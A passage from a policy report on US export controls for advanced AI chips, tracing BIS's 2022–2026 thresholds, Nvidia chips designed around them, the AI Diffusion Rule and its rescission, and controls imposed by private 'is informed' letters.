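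The slower connection was a modest obstacle, because engineers can arrange training so that chips exchange less data or exchange it while they are calculating. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, one of the strongest open models at the time, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already written in October 2023 that some chips outside the 2022 threshold offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

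In a comment period, an independent engineer might have pointed out that the transfer limit was easy to design around. But Nvidia, which knew the most about it, would have gained by keeping quiet, and Chinese buyers could have stocked up on A100s while comments were open. The case is stronger evidence that BIS needed outside technical advice than that it needed public comment. BIS already had such advice from its committees, though, and still chose a test that Nvidia could satisfy by changing one specification.

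### How BIS answered the comments

The chip rule that BIS released on 17 October 2023, alongside a separate rule for chipmaking equipment, is the best record of what comments achieved. In it, BIS summarised each topic the comments raised and replied to it.

The most important change that the Bureau of Industry and Security credited to commenters was the switch to TPP. Several had objected that the 2022 rule did not define an "operation" and that companies could reach different totals for the same chip. The rule's notes set the bit length by the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so on a literal reading the A100 might score 312 × 32, or 9,984, instead of 4,992. A chip with half the A100's power would then also exceed the threshold. The bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide,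 but decided to rewrite the test after talking to its information systems committee. The TPP formula bases the bit length only on the numbers being multiplied.

Commenters also found a mistake in the 2022 rule, which had accidentally put a broader national security control on technology for computers containing advanced chips. According to the commenter, companies therefore needed authorisation to share the technology with any country except Canada, including when they shared it with foreign employees in the United States. BIS replied that it had not intended this and corrected the rule, but the mistake had been law for almost 13 months when the correction took effect. This is the strongest example in the October 2023 rule of what prior comment could have prevented, because the correction did not weaken security and anyone who knew the control list well could have spotted the problem in a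 draft.

In 2022 BIS used a catch-all phrase to cover products that met the chip threshold but were classified under other codes, such as encryption equipment. Companies said their compliance systems could not handle the phrase, and BIS later replaced it with specific entries under nine existing codes. BIS also stated in the regulations that its limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories did not apply to published information or fundamental research, as universities had feared they might.

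BIS turned down requests that would have narrowed the controls:

- A commenter wanted to exempt civilian computers containing a single controlled chip. BIS refused because buyers could then evade the control by putting chips into larger products.
- Another wanted the controls on foreign-made goods to cover only products that already needed a licence for China, and warned that foreign manufacturers would otherwise stop using American parts. BIS kept the wider scope because it considered even some low-level items a concern, though it promised to watch for signs of this.
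- A third asked BIS to let companies use licence exceptions to repair and replace equipment they had lawfully shipped before October 2022, even if the end use was now restricted. BIS answered that it no longer supported the use of such equipment in China, and that withholding parts would make the controls more effective.

BIS also rejected the complaint that it had abandoned a long-standing practice of consulting before publishing rules. It replied that it had usually proposed rules first during Export Control Reform, when the government was moving less sensitive military items from the State Department's list to BIS's. Those items were already controlled, so waiting was safe. Before then, BIS wrote, the "vast majority" of its rules had been direct final or interim final rules.

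The quality of BIS's replies varied a lot. Some explain over several paragraphs how BIS interprets a term. But when a commenter questioned whether the new controls on foreign-made products were legal, BIS replied in one sentence that it had determined they were consistent with ECRA. Such an answer would be risky for an agency facing ordinary court review, but section 1762 exempts BIS from that review.

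One commenter warned that Chinese developers could rent computing power from data centres in other countries instead of buying chips. BIS said it shared the concern and asked the public what rules might help, but it did not issue a threshold for such rentals until November 2026.

Commenters seem to have said little about the 4,800 threshold itself. BIS grouped six topics under 3A090, all concerning definitions, calculations or overlap with other codes, and none proposed a different number. BIS wrote these summaries, so they may leave something out, but one would expect this pattern when an agency publishes a number without its basis. Another commenter asked BIS to publish its policy reasons for the electronics and computer controls, or at least show them to the advisory committees. BIS answered that it tried to share such background with the committees, "particularly during closed TAC sessions".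 An engineer who is not on a committee may therefore never learn why BIS set a threshold where it did.

### The October 2023 threshold

The new version of 3A090 replaced the transfer rate with performance density (TPP relative to die area) and has two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
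| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is controlled if it matches any one row. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, so the controls don't cover most gaming cards. BIS created a licence exception for data centre chips in the lower tier and for gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China, and officials have 25 days to object.

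BIS explained the density test better than any of the 2022 numbers. It wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company cut the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. Each would also have a third of the die area, so its density would still be about 6.0. The upper tier would cover these chips because 1,664 is above 1,600 and 6.0 is above 5.92. If the company cut the A100 into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, too low to be covered, but a buyer would need to connect four of them to match one A100.

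BIS still did not explain how it derived 5.92 or the other new numbers. The A100's density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, which is again just above the threshold. BIS may have chosen the number with the A100 in mind, as it seems to have done in 2022.

The same rule widened the control from China and Macau to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS based this on the risk that these countries would pass chips on to China, and on reports that Chinese companies were buying through foreign subsidiaries. It attributed its new information to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community without separating them, so it is hard to know how much any comment contributed. Chip buyers in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam had little reason to comment on the 2022 threshold, which did not apply to exports to their countries. Under ordinary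 rulemaking, an agency that had proposed a control on China would probably have needed a new proposal to extend it this far.

Most of the rule took effect 31 days after BIS released it, but the delay ended early for the most important products. On 23 October, six days after the release, the government privately told Nvidia that the licence requirement already applied to its data centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

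BIS also contradicted itself about the transfer rate. When asked for a clearer definition, it replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised 3A090, but the revised entry contains no transfer rate. An exporter who relied on the reply could have concluded that the A800, with its slower connection, was still outside the control. Under the revised text, the A800 needed a licence because its TPP is 4,992.

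### The H20

Nvidia had new chips ready for China within weeks. The most powerful was the H20, which uses the same large die as the H100 with much of its computing power disabled. It performs about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is roughly 2.9.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are both just below the lower tier. Either a TPP of 2,400 or a density of 3.2 would have put the chip in that tier. Nvidia therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification to sell the H20 in China under the published threshold.

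| Nvidia chip | TPP | NVLink rate (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 threshold | October 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its connection to other chips is just as fast, since BIS no longer counted the transfer rate. It also reads its memory slightly faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the H100. Neither threshold measured memory speed, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. The H20 is therefore much more useful for running models than its TPP suggests.

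The threshold worked roughly as intended if judged by BIS's stated aim in 2023, which was to control chips for training advanced models, because the H20 is far weaker than the H100 for training. But in April 2025 BIS imposed a licence requirement on the H20 by private letter, which suggests that officials had come to see the published test as too narrow.

A comment period would not have prevented Nvidia from designing chips to the limits. Any clear threshold encourages companies to do that, and a proposed rule would have given Nvidia even more time. But comments might have helped if someone had publicly asked whether BIS meant to leave out memory speed.

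### Corrections and gaps, 2024 to 2025

BIS corrected both October 2023 rules in an interim final rule that took effect on 4 April 2024, less than five months after those rules had come into force. In the October 2023 text, for example, Note 3 to the chip entry refers to a Note 4 that does not exist. The April rule also split the licence exception for less powerful chips in two, so that exporters could more easily tell which shipments required them to notify BIS. Rules that go through notice and comment also contain drafting errors, but the public can read them while they are still proposals.

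The December 2024 rule dealt with larger gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors. Chinese companies that make their own processors still need this memory, and the earlier rules had not controlled it as a separate product. BIS also extended its controls over foreign chipmaking equipment after finding that Chinese factories were still buying such equipment made with American technology or containing chips made with it.

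BIS released that rule on 2 December, and it took effect the same day, though companies had until 31 December to comply with many of the changes. BIS was then still reviewing comments on the October 2023 and April 2024 rules. It promised to address those comments, and any on the new rule, "as needed in a subsequent rule", which lets BIS decide that no answer is needed.

BIS had acted on some of the comments, however. Companies had asked the government to name the Chinese factories making advanced chips, because exporters could not easily identify them on their own. BIS cited those requests when it added companies to the Entity List in a separate rule on the same day, though it did not formally reply to them.

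The January 2025 foundry rule fixed a weakness in how BIS expected foundries to apply the threshold. Foundries make chips that other companies design, and they may not know a design's TPP. In October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat it as a warning sign, and investigate, if a customer headquartered in China ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. This depended on what the foundry knew. BIS asked for better criteria at the time and accepted comments until that December.

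In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, inside an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules had for years barred from using TSMC. BIS's January 2025 rule then shifted the burden of proof to foundries, which must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data centre chip in the upper tier of 3A090. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The rule sets these increases in advance, as Congress had allowed for computer thresholds in 1985, so companies will not have to petition for them.

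BIS released the foundry rule on 15 January 2025. It took effect the next day, and most compliance was due by 31 January. BIS had been looking for a better test for over a year, so it arguably had time to propose this one for public comment. But the Huawei discovery was only three months old, and Huawei's suppliers would have learned from a public proposal which orders to rush.

### Response times and final rules

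| Rule | Release to effect | Comment window after publication | Comments | Published response | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 14 days for the chip threshold, none for some equipment | 60 days, extended into January 2023 | 43 | After about 12 months | No |
| October 2023 (chips) | 31 days for most provisions | 54 days | – | Partial, after about 14 months | No |
| April 2024 corrections | 6 days | 25 days | – | None known | No |
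| December 2024 | Same day | 57 days, extended to 99 | 13 | None known | No |
| January 2025 (foundries) | 1 day | 57 days | – | None known | No |

The 43 comments are those the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted as responsive when it answered them. BIS has not given a tally for the rules marked with a dash. The October 2023 chip rule shared a docket with the October 2022 rule, so the docket's total would combine comments on both. The Federal Register's record of the December 2024 BIS rule showed 13 comments in mid-March 2025, just after the deadline, and almost 16,000 page views by August 2026.

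The fall from 43 comments to 13 is weak evidence that companies had stopped expecting answers, because it could have other explanations. One letter from a trade association can represent dozens of companies, large firms can raise problems with BIS directly, and the December 2024 comment period spanned a change of administration. The two rules also covered different products.

Other agencies also leave comments unanswered. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a sample of major rules (mostly those with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million) from 2003 to 2010. Agencies had issued 123 of the sampled rules without first proposing them. They had asked for comments on 77 of these, but for 26 of the 77 they had neither responded nor issued a follow-up rule. GAO called this a missed opportunity,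 because agencies that did respond often improved their rules. It recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond.

Agencies in GAO's sample followed up about two-thirds of the time. BIS has fully answered the comments on one of the five chip rules in the table and acted on some of the comments on another. Five rules are too few for a firm comparison, and security agencies may have reasons not to respond that health or transport agencies lack. But the delay is now hard to explain by how recent the rules are. By December 2026, even the foundry rule was almost two years old, and the comments on the October 2023 rule had been pending for about three years.

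BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the October 2022 rule, although the government's regulatory agenda still listed one as planned in 2025.

Exporters' duties would not change if BIS finalised the rule unamended, but finalising it would require BIS to decide which comments to accept and to defend the thresholds it kept. Medicare law generally gives the health department three years to finalise an interim final rule. If the department misses that deadline, the rule lapses unless the department has published a notice explaining why it needs longer. ECRA has no such provision, and the October 2022 rule was still interim on its fourth anniversary.

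## The AI Diffusion Rule, from drafting to rescission

With the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS tried to control where in the world anyone could build a large cluster of AI chips. Its earlier chip rules had covered China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to ship the most advanced chips to any country and put the first export controls on AI models. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It took effect that day, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

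### A year of study within the government

In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS wrote that it had spent the past year studying the question with the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. It did not mention consulting companies or foreign governments. Officials concluded that every export of advanced chips or models carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is in an allied country. But they also thought that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need to build some of their clusters abroad. BIS therefore wanted moderate amounts of computing power to spread widely while the largest training clusters stayed in low-risk countries.

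News of the draft got out before the rule's release on 13 January 2025. On 5 January, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, wrote in a blog post that the rule would be among "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". He argued that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80% and hand that market to Chinese ones. Two days later, the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents many of the largest American technology companies, objected to the rush to publish the rule before President Biden left office.

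On the day of the release, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had acted "without any meaningful input from industry". Ned Finkle, who runs government affairs at Nvidia, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret".

The White House, by contrast, described ten months of talks with companies, members of Congress and allied governments in a fact sheet. Officials also told reporters that the United States led China in AI by perhaps six to 18 months and had to act quickly to protect that lead. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also defended the rule. In *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, it judged that this rule and the foundry rule of the same week closed most of the loopholes that had let Chinese companies get controlled chips, such as buying them through third parties or renting data centres abroad.

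The two accounts of the consultation can both be true, because officials can discuss chip policy with companies for months without showing anyone a draft. The leak also made access to the draft uneven. Oracle knew enough to criticise it in detail, but a university in Poland or a data centre company in India probably learned of its country's cap only from the published rule.

### How the chip limits worked

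The new licence requirement covered chips in the upper tier of 3A090, such as Nvidia's H100, and computers containing them. What a buyer had to do depended mainly on where it was located and where it or its parent company had its headquarters.

Companies in the United States and 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could generally keep buying chips without a licence. They had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled AI model. BIS said it chose countries that had measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared security interests. It did not publish its assessment of any country, so Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel could not see why they were left off the list. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China, the rest of Country Group D:5, and Macau.

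Every other country, from India to Iceland, was in a middle group with limits on quantity. A buyer there had three ways to get chips:

- **A small order.** Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Sales through distributors did not qualify.
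- **An ordinary licence.** BIS would presume approval until the country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole of 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. It could raise the limit by up to 100% for a country whose government gave security assurances.
- **Approval as a "validated end user".** A company could put its data centres through an intensive security review. If it passed, it had its own, much larger limit in each country, and its chips did not count towards the country's limit.

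An Indian company ordering 10,000 H100s would have needed a licence, because the order would have come to about 158 million TPP, nearly six times the small-order limit. Five such orders would have used up India's three-year allocation, which was the same as that of Iceland, a country of about 400,000 people.

The limits for approved companies rose over time:

| Period | Limit per company in each country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
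|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could instead apply for a single approval covering data centres almost anywhere outside Group D:5. Approved companies could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

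### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model responds. Training a leading model takes months on thousands of chips, but a thief can copy the finished weights onto ordinary storage drives. BIS created a new code, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, a typical rate for training, would take about two months to perform that many operations.

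The control covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Anyone could publish a model's weights without a licence, and foreign customers could still use a closed model over the internet. But BIS claimed jurisdiction over models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. It warned cloud providers to be suspicious when the American subsidiary of a company from outside the partner countries wanted to train a model above the threshold.

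BIS expected the threshold to rise as published models improved. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free, so it exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best published one. In the control list, it expressed this exemption as an amount of training:

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and C

Here C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by widely used benchmarks.

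The explanation and the control list do not quite match. Suppose a company trained a closed model inefficiently, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and it turned out weaker than a free model trained with 10^25. The company would need no licence under the explanation, because its model was weaker, but it would need one under the control list, because it had used more operations than either 10^26 or C. C is also hard to determine, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

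A week after the release, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best on reasoning tests. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, whose published size and training data imply about 3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Critics could cite R1 as evidence that training compute poorly predicts what a model can do, though BIS had claimed only that compute was a "reasonable proxy" and that more of it improves a model of a given design. BIS had also promised to consider better measures. The threshold would soon have mattered, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took more than 10^26 operations.

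### What BIS explained and what it asserted

BIS explained some of the rule's numbers much better than others:

| Number | Basis given in the preamble |
|---|---|
| 790 million TPP per country | No calculation; BIS wrote that it would allow models "short of the frontier" |
| 633 million to 5,064 million TPP per approved company | About 12 months behind the largest training clusters, from an analysis BIS did not publish |
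| 26.9 million TPP for small orders | "Well below" what the most advanced models need, with no estimate |
| 253 million TPP, above which exporters to partner countries had to send BIS the buyer's certificate | None |
| 25%, 7% and 50% limits on where companies put their computing power | None |
| 10^26 operations | Weaker models were already available abroad; unnamed government experts agreed that stronger ones would be dangerous |
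| Extra training allowed on published models: 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of training, whichever is higher | "Relatively small" |

BIS seems to have built the chip limits around the H100, though it never mentioned the chip in the preamble. The company limits are exact multiples of 15,825, which is almost exactly the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Divided by that figure, they start at 40,000 chips and go up by 20,000 a quarter, then by 50,000 from the second quarter of 2026. The White House fact sheet also described the rule's limits as 1,700, 50,000 and 320,000 "advanced GPUs". Officials probably chose round numbers of chips and multiplied them by the H100's approximate TPP.

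BIS may still have had good reasons for choosing round numbers. The company limits roughly triple in a year, which fits BIS's remark that leading developers were increasing the scale of training by "several multiples each year". The limit for late 2025 also matches the 100,000-chip cluster that xAI had built in Memphis about a year earlier, in 2024. But without the analysis, outsiders could not test whether a one-year gap was enough, or question why the limit stayed the same throughout 2027.

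BIS could have defended the small-order limit in one sentence, by noting that 1,700 H100s running at the same 40% of peak speed would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations.

The country limit is harder to justify. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could train a model at the 10^26 threshold in about two months, although BIS considered such models too dangerous to export to most of the world. The cap might still have kept the country behind the leaders, who were building bigger clusters, and BIS could have spread its licences across many buyers. BIS did not discuss the point.

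BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. The first, which a reader could check, was that controls on weaker models would not work because companies were already storing them around the world and foreign developers were offering their own. The second was that "technical experts from across the U.S. government agree" that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities much easier. BIS did not name the experts or describe any tests. It cited public reports from the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security on how AI might help people make weapons, but not as support for the threshold.

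Some of the instructions also conflicted. BIS wrote that it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" for controlled weights, but later set a presumption of approval for partner countries. It defined the country limit as a three-year total, then said it would measure progress by adding up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". An exporter could reasonably have read the second statement to mean that the limit reset every January.

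BIS expected the rule to generate 800 more submissions, only eight times the increase it later predicted for the H200 rule, which changed the review policy for one class of chips. By BIS's own estimates of the time each submission takes, the 800 would take about 395 hours if all were licence applications and 1,200 hours if all concerned licence exceptions. BIS did not say how it had arrived at 800 or what mix it expected.

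The published rule contains no cost-benefit analysis. BIS treated the rule as "significant", but gave no estimate of lost sales, the cost of securing data centres or the harm the rule might prevent. BIS may have given the White House an unpublished assessment. Because it had not issued a proposed rule, it did not prepare a small-business analysis either.

### Four months to comment before complying

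BIS delayed compliance partly because, under ECRA, its rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". The rule placed new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry, so BIS wanted companies to have time to study it and comment before they had to comply. It gave them 120 days from publication, at least twice the usual length of a comment period.

Companies had four months before they needed to apply for licences under the rule, which gave them much of what a proposal would have. They could read the exact text, work out what it would cost and tell BIS, which could still amend it. BIS could have fixed mistakes such as the conflicting instructions on weights and country limits in that time.

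A proposed rule has no legal effect until the agency finalizes it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies would have had to comply on 15 May 2025 even if BIS had taken no further action after January. Comments were due the same day, so BIS had left itself no time to consider last-minute comments before compliance began. It also did not have to respond to any of the comments.

The limits had some effect during the comment period, because BIS said it would count exports against them from 13 January. That discouraged buyers from stockpiling chips, but it also meant that a country could use up part of its allocation while companies were still arguing about how large that allocation should be.

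The design also made the rule slightly harder for the next administration to undo. On 20 January 2025 President Trump told agencies to consider postponing rules that had been published but had not yet taken effect. The Diffusion Rule had already taken effect, so the new administration could not postpone it that way. It could have let a proposed rule lapse, but it had to issue another rule to remove this one from the regulations.

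Biden's officials had decided that compliance could wait four months, which makes it hard to argue that there was no time to ask for comments first. They could reply that a proposal would have left the decision to the next administration, which might never have finished the rule, letting China catch up. That risk was serious if the controls were as important as they believed.

The BIS (2025) rule had received 67 comments by mid-May 2025, according to the Federal Register, compared with 43 for the October 2022 rule and 13 for the December 2024 rule. The larger number is unsurprising for a rule that affected almost every country.

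Companies made the main arguments publicly while the comment period was open. Nvidia wanted the whole rule withdrawn. In February Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, urged the administration to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the quantity limits for the middle group of countries. He argued that customers in places such as Poland, Switzerland and India would doubt whether American companies could keep supplying them and might turn to China.

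The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter. In April it argued that BIS should lower the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could split a large purchase into orders that needed no licence. It also suggested letting middle-group countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements with the US government.

All three companies had something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft runs data centres abroad, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need the chips. But Microsoft and Anthropic discussed specific limits and what would happen if BIS changed them, whereas commenters had said little about the 4,800 threshold in 2022. The limits were easier to debate this time because anyone could see how many chips a buyer would get.

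BIS announced its decision to rescind the rule two days before the comment period closed, so it could not have read the last comments before deciding. The change of president probably influenced the decision more than the comments did.

### Non-enforcement by press release

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block, BIS had already called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department gave no date for the replacement. In the 13 May announcement, BIS also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. It thus relaxed one worldwide policy and tightened another without changing the text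 of any regulation.

The announcement did not make clear whether BIS had rescinded the rule. BIS wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would stay in the regulations until the process was complete.

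BIS tried to finish sooner. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule to OIRA on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework. Because BIS had sent OIRA a final rule, the public would have had no chance to comment on a proposal.

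Warren had asked whether the announcement was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The department argued that it had only taken a first step and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in May 2026. It accepted that the planned rescission was unfinished, but found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and applied to everyone. GAO cited the department's claim that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace" as evidence that the decision affected companies' rights and duties.

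GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The rule therefore still required companies to get a licence, although the department had assured them that it would not enforce this. That assurance was probably enough for an exporter selling to a German car maker, but relying on it was much riskier for anyone selling to a Chinese-owned company.

### The dispute over Chinese-owned companies abroad

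In May 2026, a year after the announcement, officials and exporters began to dispute whether it had accidentally removed an older control on Chinese companies. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how the problem arose:

1. From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, even if the company itself was in, say, Malaysia. BIS put this in section 744.23 of its regulations, among its controls on particular users.
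2. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. A separate control on Chinese subsidiaries was no longer needed for those chips, since every buyer in every country now needed a licence or an exception.
3. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The only text that still required a licence for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia to buy the most powerful chips was in the worldwide requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce.

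BIS had moved the requirement only for chips in the upper tier of 3A090, such as the H100. It left the requirement for lower-tier chips where it was, so the law was clearer for the weaker chips than for the stronger ones.

Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that an anonymous paper about the gap was circulating in Washington in late May 2026, with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". The paper was dated Friday, and BIS published its guidance that Sunday. BIS wrote that exporters still needed a licence because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and BIS had promised only to stop enforcing the rule's "new compliance requirements".

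That is a sensible reading of what BIS meant, and some lawyers shared it. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that non-enforcement had effectively brought back the 2023 requirement. But the original announcement was broader than the guidance implied, so an exporter who took it literally had a plausible defence. Morrison Foerster wrote in an update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* that officials were not to enforce the rule or the licence requirements due to start on 15 May 2025. GAO had called this a "blanket" policy less than three weeks before the guidance.

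Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described an internal dispute among officials that week over whether the administration had left a loophole. On 2 June, Senators Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

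Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought this way. One industry source estimated the number for Freifeld and Potkin in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying "at scale". Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because a private letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get a licence. Both accounts could be true, since a letter to Nvidia would not automatically bind other companies that build and sell servers containing its chips.

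BIS also let legitimate data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, took this and the rest of the guidance to suggest that American companies had made illegal sales. The guidance is weak evidence of that, because BIS might have written it to reassure operators even if it knew of no illegal sales. McGuire said the guidance left a second gap, because foundries such as TSMC no longer had to do extra checks for Chinese front companies when they made high-end AI chips.

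The gap arose mainly because BIS changed the law's effect by press release. In a formal rescission, even a final rule without a comment period, BIS would have had to write out which requirements it was deleting and which it was restoring. The missing comment period only made it less likely that someone would point out the gap in 2025. If BIS had proposed the rescission for comment, lawyers for exporters would have compared the deleted and restored requirements and probably exposed the problem earlier.

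The confusion continued after the guidance. In a review of the first half of 2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted that BIS had still not removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would, as part of its interim final rule on remote access to computing power. BIS created, stopped enforcing and rescinded the worldwide scheme without first proposing any of these steps for public comment.

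In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". That fits its view that only the new requirements had been on hold. But in its May guidance, the bureau had said it was enforcing the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies under a paragraph of section 742.6 whose text came from the Diffusion Rule.

The rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement and code 4E091, and with them the 10^26 threshold for model weights. It also removed several of the licence exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, two important parts survived:

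- **An exception for manufacturing.** Private companies outside Group D:5 and Macau can receive controlled chips without a licence to develop, produce or store such products, as long as their headquarters and ultimate parent are also outside those places. They cannot use the chips to train AI models. BIS had created the exception to limit disruption to supply chains.
- **Worldwide reach over foreign-made chips.** Before the Diffusion Rule, advanced chips made abroad with American technology came under this part of US jurisdiction only in certain cases, mainly when they were going to listed groups of countries. The Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere, and BIS kept that wording. This does not mean that every sale needs a licence, but it allows BIS to add a country to the licence requirement without first extending its jurisdiction there.

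## Controls imposed by private letter

BIS can also create a licence requirement without publishing anything, by writing to a company that it now needs a licence to sell a particular product or to supply a particular customer. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter, because the requirement starts once BIS has informed the company. BIS used such letters to control Nvidia's A100 before it had a published test for AI chips, and later to control the H20, which fell below the published threshold.

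### How an "is informed" letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts by finding that certain exports carry an "unacceptable risk" of ending up in a use that the EAR restrict. Section 744.21 covers military uses and military users in China, Russia and five other countries. Section 744.23 gives BIS a similar power over exports for supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Other sections cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. The EAR do not define an unacceptable risk, and BIS does not have to show the company its evidence. It can use the power for any item within its jurisdiction, including items that normally need no licence.

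Under section 744.21, only BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. Notice can be oral, but a signed written notice must follow within two working days. The section does not require the official to consult other departments first, though BIS may do so in practice.

BIS has to tell the company in the notice which exports need a licence. It does not have to explain how it chose a technical limit, and it does not have to set an end date or promise to issue a rule later.

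A letter binds only the company that receives it. A rival with an equivalent product can keep selling until it gets its own letter, unless a published control already applies. For example, a company that knows it is supplying a Chinese military user may need a licence under section 744.21 even if BIS has not written to it.

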